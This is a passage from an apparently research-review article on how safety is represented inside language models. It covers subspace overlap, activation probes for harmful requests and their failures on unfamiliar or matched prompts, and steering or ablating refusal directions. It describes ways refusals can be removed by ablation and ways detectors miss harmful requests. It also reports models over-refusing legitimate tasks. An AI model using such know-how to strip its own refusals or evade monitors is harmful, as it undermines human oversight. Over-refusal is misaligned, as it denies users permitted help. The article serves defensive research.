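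In this experiment, losing "utility" means losing a newly learned skill, and removing all of T would restore the aligned model. Consistent with this, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 61–62% and 64–65% in the two smaller Qwen models under every projection. Their refusal rates on harmless XSTest prompts stayed at or below 6%, so the lower harm scores did not come from general over-refusal. Applying the projections to ten layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one at a time, did not separate harm from mathematics at any layer.

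These results count against filters that take their directions from S, but they do not rule out other choices of direction. For example, *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) reports that a different projection defence kept Llama 2's average harmful score at 2.4%, about its original level, while improving its performance on the new tasks.

### Overlap between changes in the weights

In the third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues used MSO to compare the weight changes from mathematics training, harmful training and the developers' alignment training. Every pair overlapped more than the random baseline. They reasoned that if there were a safety subspace, alignment and harmful training would share it, since both affect safety. But the strongest overlap was between mathematics and harmful training, and alignment and harmful training were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any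 model.

This is evidence against a dominant safety subspace, but differences in training setup could also explain the ranking. The mathematics and harmful runs were both short, started from the same aligned model, and used the same optimiser and learning rate, so they might overlap strongly whatever their data contained. Alignment started from the base model and was a much larger effort by another organisation. A small safety-specific component could also exist without dominating the energy of any of the changes.

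MSO also doesn't show whether harmful training reverses alignment. The paper compares harmful training with −S, the change that would turn the aligned model back into the base model. But S and −S span the same subspace, so they have the same MSO with any other change. Two changes can therefore have the same MSO whether they push safety in the same direction or in opposite directions.

Overlap above the random baseline is also common when safety is not involved. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) compared fine-tuned versions of one image model trained on eight unrelated datasets. The average overlap, measured as a mean squared cosine, was 0.179, while chance would give 0.018. Overlap was highest, at 0.338, between MNIST and SVHN, which are both datasets of digits, so the measure partly reflects how related two tasks are.

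Researchers have no agreed threshold for calling subspaces distinct. *PMOPD* (2026) found similarities of 0.133 to 0.151 between the changes made by training on mathematics, code and reasoning, and described these as "substantially different subspaces". Despite the partial overlap, its method uses projections to protect one task's directions while the model learns the next.

### Overlap between activations

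The fourth experiment measures activations, so it is more directly relevant to detectors. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the aligned models and versions fine-tuned on mathematics or on the contaminated mixture. They ran each model on 5,000 prompts from each of three sources: competition problems from MATH, harmful prompts from BeaverTails, and statements from ToxiGen, a dataset of hate speech. For each source, they stacked a layer's activations into a matrix, then compared the matrices using MSO. The activations for mathematics and harmful prompts overlapped more than would be expected by chance. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics, and in some cases they overlapped less.

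The paper concludes that models do not internally separate safe and unsafe "activation modes", and that safety alignment is "not cleanly separable in geometric terms". This can easily be read as a claim about linear separability, the existence of a flat boundary with all the harmful activations on one side and all the harmless ones on the other. *CSULoRA* (2026), which proposes a projection defence, cites the work as questioning whether safety-relevant behaviour is linearly separable in weights or activations.

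MSO does not test whether a classifier can separate harmful from harmless activations. It compares the directions with the most energy in each class, but a classifier can use a direction with very little energy. MSO also ignores sign. If every harmful activation were some vector v and every harmless one were −v, MSO would be 1 even though a linear probe would separate the classes perfectly. The average activation could also inflate the overlap, because the method as described never subtracts it. If all the prompts share a large component, as they often do in transformers, it will be among the top directions of every set.

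Competition mathematics problems differ from BeaverTails prompts in subject, vocabulary and notation, so almost any classifier should be able to tell them apart. If MSO shows them to be about as similar as two sets of harmful text, it fails to capture differences that are certainly present. Because the two sets differ so much, the experiment also provides little evidence about the hard cases for a detector, where harmful and harmless requests resemble each other. Repeating the experiment on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusals in place of MATH, produced the same pattern.

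Another difficulty is that the main experiment used the last token the model generated, while many detectors use the tokens before the answer. The activation at the last token reflects the answer as well as the request, and it may mostly reflect that the answer is ending. A check on two Qwen models with earlier groups of tokens gave similar results, but it still measured MSO, not classification.

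Methods that look for a contrast between the classes treat the same kind of data very differently from MSO. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) built a safety subspace for guard models, which classify content as safe or harmful. Before applying singular value decomposition, it added up to 32 copies of the harmful-minus-harmless mean difference to the activations, each multiplied by five, to make this difference dominate the top directions. MSO has no such step. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) found that high-level information about meaning forms linearly separable representations, most clearly in deeper layers and under prompts that elicit reasoning or alignment behaviour. These measurements and those of Ponkshe and colleagues could both be correct, although the paper's title seems to contradict their work directly.

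Ponkshe and colleagues accept part of this in an appendix, where they say that their claims are compatible with the success of activation steering, which finds directions that influence refusal in one fixed model. They dispute the stronger assumption that a stable subspace encodes safety alone and can be edited without affecting other skills.

### Safety training and the model's original weights

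*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. The team fine-tuned chat models on about 4,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. With LoRA, Qwen 2.5 7B's attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts written to defeat refusal, fell from 40% to 8%, while its accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 71.2% to 70.2%. Training all the weights on the same data cut the attack success rate to almost zero but reduced the mathematics score to 60.4%. However, LoRA lowered Mistral 7B's score on MMLU from 56.8% to 53.4%.

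To explain the difference, Mou and colleagues compared each safety update with the model's original weights. They took the top eight input directions of each and measured similarity as the largest cosine between a direction from the update and one from the original weights. This similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. They concluded that LoRA avoids interfering with the model's existing transformations because it puts safety into a subspace nearly orthogonal to them.

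This does not contradict the MSO results, because the two papers measure different things:

| | Ponkshe and colleagues | Mou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objects compared | Two changes in the weights | A change in the weights and the original weights |
| Directions | Output directions | Input directions |
| Number of directions | Enough to hold a chosen share of the energy | Eight of each |
| Score | Sum of squared cosines, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 | Largest single cosine |

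Suppose a weight matrix responds mainly to directions x and y, and safety and mathematics training both change it along z. The safety update would then be orthogonal to the model's main directions but overlap completely with the mathematics update. Both papers' findings would hold, and later mathematics training could still damage safety.

The orthogonality claim should also be compared with a random baseline. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. The largest of the thousands of cosines across a whole model would be about 0.06 by chance. LoRA's similarity of under 0.1 is therefore close to what an update with no particular relation to the top eight directions would produce. The 0.4 for full training is surprising because it is well above this baseline.

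Avoiding eight directions also doesn't guarantee no interference. The paper's derivation requires the original matrix to have almost no effect on inputs along the safety directions. This would hold if the safety directions were orthogonal to every input direction the matrix uses, but the matrix uses thousands of input directions.

The models' behaviour provides better evidence for the practical claim. Mou and colleagues found that LoRA refusal training changed activations less than full training did on harmless instructions and more on jailbreaks, as a selective safety update should. Compared with LoRA adapters they trained on finance and code, the safety adapter was less similar to the original weights and did less damage to general performance.

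*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) tested the idea more directly by projecting each safety update into directions that general tasks do not use. It reports better safety than existing methods, with no loss of accuracy on mathematics, code or instruction-following. These results suggest that safety training can work well within those limits, but they do not settle whether its effects will survive later training.

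### Measurements from 2026

Later papers have often cited the entanglement finding without retesting it. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites it as evidence that safety is "highly entangled with general learning". *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Ponkshe and colleagues among works showing that safety lies in a remarkably low-dimensional subspace, although Ponkshe and colleagues found nearly the opposite.

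The closest thing to a replication is *You Snooze, You Lose*, in which Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of LoRA adapters on Qwen 2.5 7B for eight professional domains. One adapter in each pair learned only from domain data, while the other also learned from safety examples. Subtracting the first from the second gives the change that makes the adapter safe. These changes were almost unrelated across domains, with an average cosine of 0.028. Within each pair, the unsafe and safe adapters had an average cosine of 0.207.

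These results support the view that no fixed direction in the weights makes every model safe, though they may exaggerate it. Two matrices can have a low cosine and still share a subspace. In the image models described above, the average cosine was 0.083 and the subspace overlap was 0.179. Some of the difference between adapters may also be random variation between training runs. Retraining on the same domain with a new random seed would show how large that variation is.

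Arazzi and colleagues found much more regularity in the activations than in the weights. They computed one harmful-minus-harmless direction from the base model, then used a neural network to convert an unsafe adapter into a safer one. The conversion moved harmful prompts by 36.7 units along that direction, but moved harmless questions from the adapter's own domain by only 6.1. So different changes in the weights can have a similar and fairly selective effect on activations, and a common safety subspace may exist in the activations even if none is found in the weights.

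Other measurements show that safety is concentrated in a few directions, though those directions could also matter for other skills. Guo and colleagues estimated the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change to the weights in each direction alters the probability of a given answer. Within the 64 largest components, the top one accounted for 49% of the total for refusals and 27% for answers to science questions. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that different refusal examples push the weights in nearly the same direction, so one example can stand in for a whole batch. This could be partly because refusals tend to have similar wording.

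*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between activation subspaces for behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The measure was the average squared cosine of the angles between subspaces, which is equivalent to MSO when both subspaces have the same number of dimensions. Interventions on one behaviour tended to change another more when their subspaces overlapped more. Intervening on some behaviours also affected many others, but not the reverse. MSO alone cannot be used to predict this asymmetry, because it has the same value in both directions.

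All of these overlaps were measured at one point in training, and further training can change them. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed a model in which safety depends on a small set of sensitive directions and fine-tuning initially moves at right angles to them. They proved that if the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards those directions, movement along them initially grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage to safety at least as fast as the fourth power. Under those assumptions, fine-tuning can still damage safety even if the sensitive directions are identified perfectly and the first steps avoid them.

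## Tests of activation-based detectors on unfamiliar requests

Researchers find out how many requests a detector will misjudge by training a probe on one collection of requests and testing it on another, because measuring the overlap between subspaces does not show this. Probes usually make almost no errors on new examples from their own training datasets, but they often do much worse on requests from other sources. This may be because the activations contain too little information about harm, the probe learned to recognise something else from its training data, or the threshold is in the wrong place.

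### Probes trained on mismatched datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case against probes in *False Sense of Security*. They recorded the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt and trained a standard classifier on one harmless and one harmful dataset. In every model they tried, the classifier was more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

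The next experiments used new datasets. The harmless training data came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful data came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the accuracy of the Llama-3.1-8B probes.

| Test data | Trained with BeaverTailsEval | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training datasets | 99.5% | 99.4% |
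| Dolly (all harmless) | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| HarmBench (all harmful) | 29.0% | 7.5% |
| AdvBench (all harmful) | 41.7% | 15.2% |

Each new dataset contains only one class, so accuracy on HarmBench is the share of harmful requests that the probe catches at its default threshold. The chance level is therefore not 50%, and a lower figure does not necessarily mean the probe is worse than guessing. A probe that never flagged anything would get 0% on HarmBench and 100% on Dolly. Some of the failure seems to come from a badly placed threshold. In all seven models, training with ForbiddenQuestions instead of BeaverTailsEval gave higher accuracy on Dolly and lower accuracy on HarmBench, as raising the threshold would.

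The threshold can't fully explain this, though. With ForbiddenQuestions, the probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the harmful HarmBench prompts, so it was detecting something other than harm.

A likely candidate is the form of the request. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". A probe could separate them almost perfectly by labeling questions harmful and instructions harmless. AdvBench and HarmBench are also mostly instructions, so this probe would label nearly all of their requests harmless. Wang and colleagues did not test this directly, but one of their checks supports it. Probes that read the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text, had 94% to 98% accuracy on familiar data. A question mark as the last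 token of the prompt might be enough to produce that accuracy.

In an exploratory LessWrong post, Maruyama and Pace describe a similar result for BeaverTails and Alpaca. They computed difference-in-means directions at 39 points during the training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The AUROC was already about 0.9 near the start, when the weights were still close to random and the model could not have learned what harm is.

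### Rewriting the requests

Wang and colleagues ran three further studies to find out what their probes had learned. In the first, they trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, on the same data. The classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar datasets, mostly above 95%. Wording alone is therefore enough to tell the datasets apart, though the probes may not have relied on the same words.

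The second study, a more direct test, used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes were trained on the original harmful requests and on harmless requests from Alpaca or Dolly, and they flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites. They were evidently responding to phrasing. However, their training data had few harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, so phrasing was usually enough to tell the two apart.

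In the third study, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites. The probes now classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. This confirms that phrasing mattered, but it is weak evidence that the probes work on paraphrased text, because every prompt in the test was harmless, so a probe that flagged nothing would have scored perfectly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts.

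Wang and colleagues conclude that over-reliance on superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Their experiments establish this for probes trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset from different sources. The same models did much better when asked directly whether a request was harmful, with accuracies of 96.5% to 100% on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models can therefore identify which of these requests are harmful, but the activations that the probes read may not contain this information unless the model is asked for it.

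### More varied training data

If mismatched datasets are the problem, training on many of them should help, because no single formatting quirk would then predict the label. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total, including harmful requests, attempts to hijack AI agents, and harmless material such as business emails. He trained probes on all but one dataset, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

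For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. The drop was between 8 and 16.5 points in the four main models. At the default threshold, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench requests, compared with 41.7% for the better of Wang and colleagues' two Llama probes. But it caught only 42.8% of HarmBench requests and flagged 17% of the business emails. Varied data therefore fixed most of the failure on blatant requests like AdvBench's, but much less of it elsewhere.

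A classifier could also identify a prompt's source dataset from its activation 89% of the time. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, average attack-detection accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Some of these directions therefore also help detect attacks, which makes it hard to remove information about the dataset without losing information about attacks. None of the seven standard remedies he tried closed the gap.

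The probe's detection rate also depended heavily on which token's activations it used, and no position was best for every dataset. Moving the probe from the last token of the request to the last token of the chat template raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on a dataset of malicious emails.

Another method changes the activations by asking the model to classify the request. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by labelling the input "malicious" or "benign". The probe read the activation at the end of this instruction, and the software then discarded the instruction so that it could not affect the answer. On unseen datasets, the instruction raised the probe's average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B,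 where the AUROC was already high. For Llama, the AUROC on HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

This suggests that a probe on the unprompted activation misses information that the model can make available. But the unexplained labels "A" and "B" improved the AUROC about as much as "malicious" and "benign", so David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects actual harmfulness.

### Matched requests

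A cleaner way to separate the possible causes is to test probes on pairs of requests that share a topic but differ in whether a model should help. For *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) assembled 450 such pairs, written by language models and checked by hand. In each of the 70 pairs in the main set, one request asks for harmful help and the other asks for legitimate work, such as analysing malware during an authorised investigation.

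He first computed a difference-in-means direction from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in each of five models. The direction's AUROC was at least 0.996 on other AdvBench prompts and XSTest's safe prompts, but on the 70 pairs the AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. A threshold chosen to catch about 95% of AdvBench requests caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The same threshold flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, so doing well on XSTest does not guarantee that a detector will let through legitimate work on dangerous subjects.

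Schwarz then changed the threshold and the training data separately. Choosing a new threshold using other matched pairs still left an average error of 23% to 33% across the two classes. Changing the training data helped much more:

| Detector | Training data | AUROC on the 70 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.70–0.86 |
| Logistic regression | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.80–0.89 |
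| Whitened difference in means | 3,008 requests in 43 categories | 0.95–0.97 |
| Three types of classifier | Other matched pairs | 0.98–0.995 |
| Word or character counts | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.54–0.57 |
| Word or character counts | Other matched pairs | 0.95–0.96 |

The whitened version rescales the activations so that directions with a lot of shared variation count for less. It used no labels from the matched pairs, so its high AUROC is strong evidence that the first probe did not fail for lack of information in the activations. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the detectors also use different layers and tokens, and only three of the five models appear in the third and fourth rows. When thresholds were set without the matched pairs, the whitened probe and a related one caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. This is a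 large improvement, but the error rate is still high for a filter that blocks requests.

Simple text classifiers trained on matched pairs did nearly as well as the probes (last row of the table), and in a separate test the activations added no measurable information beyond the text features. The wording of the pairs evidently still contains clues to which requests are unsafe, perhaps because language models describe legitimate work in characteristic terms. But activations seem to help when the training data differs from the test data, since the AdvBench-trained probes did much better than the text classifiers trained on the same prompts.

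*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found a similar benefit from matched training data when detecting malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Adding harmless counterparts of the attacks to the training data cut the false alarm rate on such counterparts from 57% to 22%. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that probes that detect whether a model is being tested can also rely on format, reaching almost 100% accuracy on standard data by recognising how test questions are formatted. It proposes including both test and non-test formats in each class.

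### What training on XSTest achieves

XSTest pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones, so it can serve as matched training data. Tsatsos trained probes on seven groups of XSTest prompts and tested them on an eighth, so the probes could not succeed by memorizing what "kill" usually means. Their AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93 in the four base models, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of characters. This gap is good evidence that the activations contain information about harm that is hard to get from word counts.

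On OR-Bench prompts, the probes had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84, only 0.03 to 0.20 above the text classifier's 0.64. The default threshold, which produced the many false alarms described earlier, caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts. A threshold set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught just 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because those prompts had lower scores.

Tsatsos also tested whether a probe trained on a base model still works after developers replace that model. He applied each probe unchanged to two successors, a chat model and a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The difference-in-means direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

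A rotation can do so little damage because a probe measures activations along only one direction. If the classes were round clouds of equal size, a probe at an angle θ to the new direction would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation d′, or 82% to 86% for the reasoning models. The probes actually kept 88% to 98%, possibly because some of the rotation was at right angles to their weights. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation did not indicate damage specific to safety.

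The probes' thresholds transferred less well than their ranking of prompts. In the reasoning models, the transferred probes flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts, compared with 29% to 42% in the base models. An operator who reuses a probe should therefore choose a new threshold, even if the AUROC has not changed. These successors differ from their base models much more than a typical company's fine-tuned model would, but they represent only two kinds of further training.

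### Probes in commercial systems

AI companies have trained probes on far more data than most academic studies use, and some use them to monitor real users. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because people defending computer systems ask very similar questions. The training data included harmless questions about security, and every test set differed in some way from the training data.

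Long prompts were the most serious problem for simple probes. A probe that averages its score over all tokens can miss a short harmful request in a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected instead computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest.

| Errors on the test sets | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Selected probe |
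|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 11.5% |
| Short harmful requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Harmful conversations missed | 63.3% | 26.3% |

Combining the token scores differently almost eliminated the near-total failure on long prompts, so the failure was not due to missing information in the activations. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Conversations that gradually become harmful remained difficult to detect, even though the training data included examples.

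The selected probe flagged harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding requests, partly because of how Kramár and colleagues chose to set the threshold. They gave an error on ordinary requests 25 times the weight of one on a harmless security question and ten times the weight of a missed attack. They say their findings informed Google's deployment of probes in Gemini.

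Anthropic's system can tolerate many more false alarms from its probe because the probe doesn't make the final decision. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that monitors conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe flagged about 5.5% of exchanges for a second classifier. The combined system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of those the probe flagged. Since requests for help with such weapons are rare, most of the probe's alarms must have been false.

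The trial does not show how many of the final refusals were mistaken. In a separate test with an earlier model, Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two external classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, so detectors with the same false positive rate on ordinary conversations can wrongly flag specialists' requests at quite different rates.

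*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) used the largest training set, made up of small labelled chunks of agents' work. Its probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in unseen records, at a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless records. Performance was still improving at a million labelled chunks, whereas Cunningham and colleagues found no benefit from using more than about a quarter of their training data. A 5% false-alarm rate would be far too high for automatic blocking, and these figures do not separate false alarms on ordinary programming from those on legitimate security work.

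### Directions that detect harm but do not control refusals

High held-out accuracy shows that a probe can separate safe from unsafe requests in one test set. It doesn't show that the probe will work on borderline requests, where the activations for safe and unsafe requests may be much closer together. It also doesn't show that the model uses the same information to refuse requests. A detector can be useful without this, but a steering vector only works if changing the activations along it changes the model's output. To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to make that change, as Arditi and colleagues did.

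*Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) studied how Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text, handles requests that are harmful only in combination with a picture. For example, a user with cold hands asks for the warmest place to put them, and the picture shows a fire. After further safety training, the model responded safely to 76% of 80 held-out test cases.

The team used nine methods to find directions that distinguish harmful combinations from harmless ones, then removed those directions from the activations in the second half of the model. Four of the methods had an AUROC of 1.000, but removing their directions reduced the share of safe responses by only 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points for random directions. With 80 cases, these differences amount to a few answers, so none of the four methods' directions probably had more effect than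 a random one.

Three other methods reduced safe responses by 26 to 45 points but also left at least 45% of the model's output incoherent. The main exception was removing the four directions along which the activations varied most. This cut safe responses by 24 points and left 90% of the output coherent, but it cut them by only 2.5 points in a version of the model with different safety training.

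Lee and colleagues show that a high AUROC is not enough to identify a direction that controls behaviour. The model may still use the information that the four perfect detectors pick up, if it encodes that information along several directions and removing one leaves enough for it to refuse. Some readable directions do control behaviour, such as the one that Arditi and colleagues found to control refusal in text-only chat models.

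*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a similar gap between detection and steering when language models were asked about things that do not exist. One direction distinguished fake names from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from the fifth layer on, but steering along it made the models' fabrications worse. Another direction made the models decline to answer but only weakly distinguished fake names from real ones. The two directions were nearly at right angles in all four models, with a cosine of 0.12 to 0.20. Rotating the detection direction by 15° towards the other one raised refusals from 13% to 60% in one held-out test.

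## Experiments that steer every request along one direction

The simplest steering experiments add the same vector to every activation, or remove one direction from all of them, regardless of the request. They show that many different directions can control refusal, and that vectors meant for other purposes, such as better formatting, can weaken a model's safety in ways that ordinary tests miss.

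### Eleven refusal directions at four strengths

Of the 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues computed, those for related subjects were the most alike. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for hate speech and for help with crime had a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and for XSTest prompts were almost at right angles to each other. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain these differences, because directions computed from different prompts of the same type had an average similarity of at least 0.95.

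The team compared the directions on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The unsteered model had refused half of each group, so its accuracy (the share of prompts it handled correctly) was 50% by construction. At a strength of α = 100, all six directions for safety and content policy made Gemma refuse every prompt. Accuracy stayed at 50% because refusal was correct only for the harmful half. The other five directions made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of harmless ones.

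This shows that a large enough push along any of the directions causes refusals. But when the model already refuses nearly everything, the directions can differ only slightly in their effect. An appendix gives results from a separate set of runs with weaker steering. The ranges below cover all 11 directions.

| Strength α | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
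| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% | 83–87% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% | 58–79% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% | 50–74% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% | 50–55% |

The directions also behave alike at α = 10, where the tradeoff is far better. Ten of the 11 directions meet the paper's target of refusing 90% of harmful prompts at that strength, so the main results come from a much stronger intervention than a developer would need.

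It is less clear that weak steering improved the model. At α = 10, Gemma refused far fewer harmless prompts than the 50% it refused unsteered, although adding a refusal vector should not make a model refuse less. Running the unsteered model again may not give 50%. An unsteered run of Llama-3-8B, for example, refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones. (The accuracy listed for that run, 71%, must be wrong if the refusal rates are right, since they imply 59%.) Without a fresh baseline for Gemma, we can't tell how much of its 83% to 87% accuracy is due to steering.

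The directions did differ in the reasons models gave for refusing. Joad and colleagues had a language model classify the answers to 25 harmful prompts per direction. When they steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all of its refusals cited its own limitations. When they used the direction for help with crime, 88% of the answers cited harm or ethics. The contrast was weaker in Llama, where safety was the most common reason for both directions.

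### A shared refusal core

Joad and colleagues explain these similar effects using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature, called a latent, has its own direction in activation space. Gemma's dictionary has 16,384 latents per layer. For each type of refusal, the team ranked the latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones.

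They then averaged the directions of the top ten latents and steered with the result. At the highest strength, Gemma refused 71% to 100% of harmful prompts and 65% to 100% of harmless ones, while randomly chosen latents had much weaker effects. They propose that the 11 directions combine many of the same latents in different proportions. Steering along any of them would then activate the shared latents that produce refusals, and the less widely shared latents would determine the wording.

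The steering results support this account better than the counts of shared latents do. According to the paper, 893 of the top 1,000 latents at layer 20 appear in the lists for all 11 types, but two of those lists share only 767, so at least one figure is wrong. Even 767 is far more than the 61 or so that two random lists would share. But few latents are active at any one token, so many of the top 1,000 may have been tied at zero. Much of the overlap could then have come from how the software broke ties.

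Removing directions gives more mixed evidence. Directional ablation subtracts from every activation its component along r:

h′ = h − (r · h) r

Every request then has a score of zero along r. Removing one safety direction stopped Gemma from refusing requests for hate speech or help with crime. It still refused 34% to 45% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities, so those refusals must partly depend on something else.

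Joad and colleagues also report that a direction computed from all 11 refusal types removed 70% to 87% of refusals in three models, which they take as evidence of a common component. The appendix shows that these are the best results from several ways of choosing prompts. The 87%, for Qwen-7B, came from prompts in a single dataset. Directions computed from equal numbers of prompts of each type removed 35% to 46% of refusals on average over five attempts. In Gemma, a direction computed from the WildGuardMix dataset removed 2% of refusals, while one computed from a filtered selection of it removed 76%. The choice of prompts therefore seems to matter at least as much as the range of refusal types they cover.

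Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested more directly how many directions are needed to control refusal. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B along one, two, three or five directions at a time. One direction was enough to make the models refuse harmless requests or stop refusing harmful ones, and adding more made little difference. Three methods of computing the direction gave distinct vectors that worked about equally well. But when a prompt instructed the model to refuse everything, removing even five directions did not reliably stop the refusals, so a model can evidently refuse for reasons that its safety directions do not capture.

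### Why over-refusals resist a global direction

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) argue in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* that trying to reduce over-refusal by removing some or all of a single direction thought to control safety refusals removes the wrong refusals. They gave Llama-3.1-8B legitimate tasks involving alarming text, such as classifying the sentiment of "How to kill a person?", and collected 48 refusals. They compared these with 75 refusals of harmful requests and 157 harmless requests that the model had answered.

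In the middle layers, the activations clustered by task. The over-refused requests lay in the clusters for their own tasks, near similar requests that the model had answered, rather than with the refused harmful requests. Maskey and colleagues then computed two directions from the average activation of the answered harmless requests, one to the average for refused harmful requests and the other to the average for over-refused requests. At layer 17, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41, so removing the first would remove only part of the second.

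| Llama-3.1-8B | Over-refusal | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| After removing the global direction | 55% → 25% | 65% → 20% |
| After task-conditioned steering | 55% → 0% | 65% → 30% |

The global method removed more correct refusals than mistaken ones. Task-conditioned steering, which uses a separate correction for each task, eliminated over-refusal and kept more of the correct refusals. But it still removed more than half of them, so a developer could hardly use it as it stands.

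The experiment is also small, with a single run on one model and 48 over-refusals that all come from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis. The clusters are unsurprising, since every request for a given task begins with the same instruction, and a simple classifier could identify the task with 80% accuracy from the first layer. The clusters alone do not show that the model refuses translations and sentiment questions for different reasons.

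Maskey and colleagues repeated the geometric analysis with 12 tasks, 233 over-refusals and two more models. The task clusters appeared in all three models, but the evidence for separate over-refusal directions became weaker. The cosine similarity between the harmful-refusal and over-refusal directions rose to 0.67 in Llama and was 0.90 in Gemma-3-4B, where they were nearly the same. In Llama, the best single direction accounted for 80% of the harmful-refusal directions and 47% of the over-refusal directions. In the other two models, these two percentages differed by only 4 to 6 points. Maskey and colleagues therefore treat their claim about over-refusal as established only for Llama.

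Joad and colleagues made a similar comparison in Gemma-2-9B and found a cosine of only about 0.1. The cosine between over-refusal directions from two collections of prompts was also low, at 0.15, although one collection contained only 23 over-refused prompts. Values range from 0.1 to 0.9 across closely comparable models, so the relationship must depend heavily on the model, the prompts or both. A developer would have to measure the cosine in their own model before deciding whether a global direction could safely reduce over-refusal.

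### Side effects of steering for other purposes

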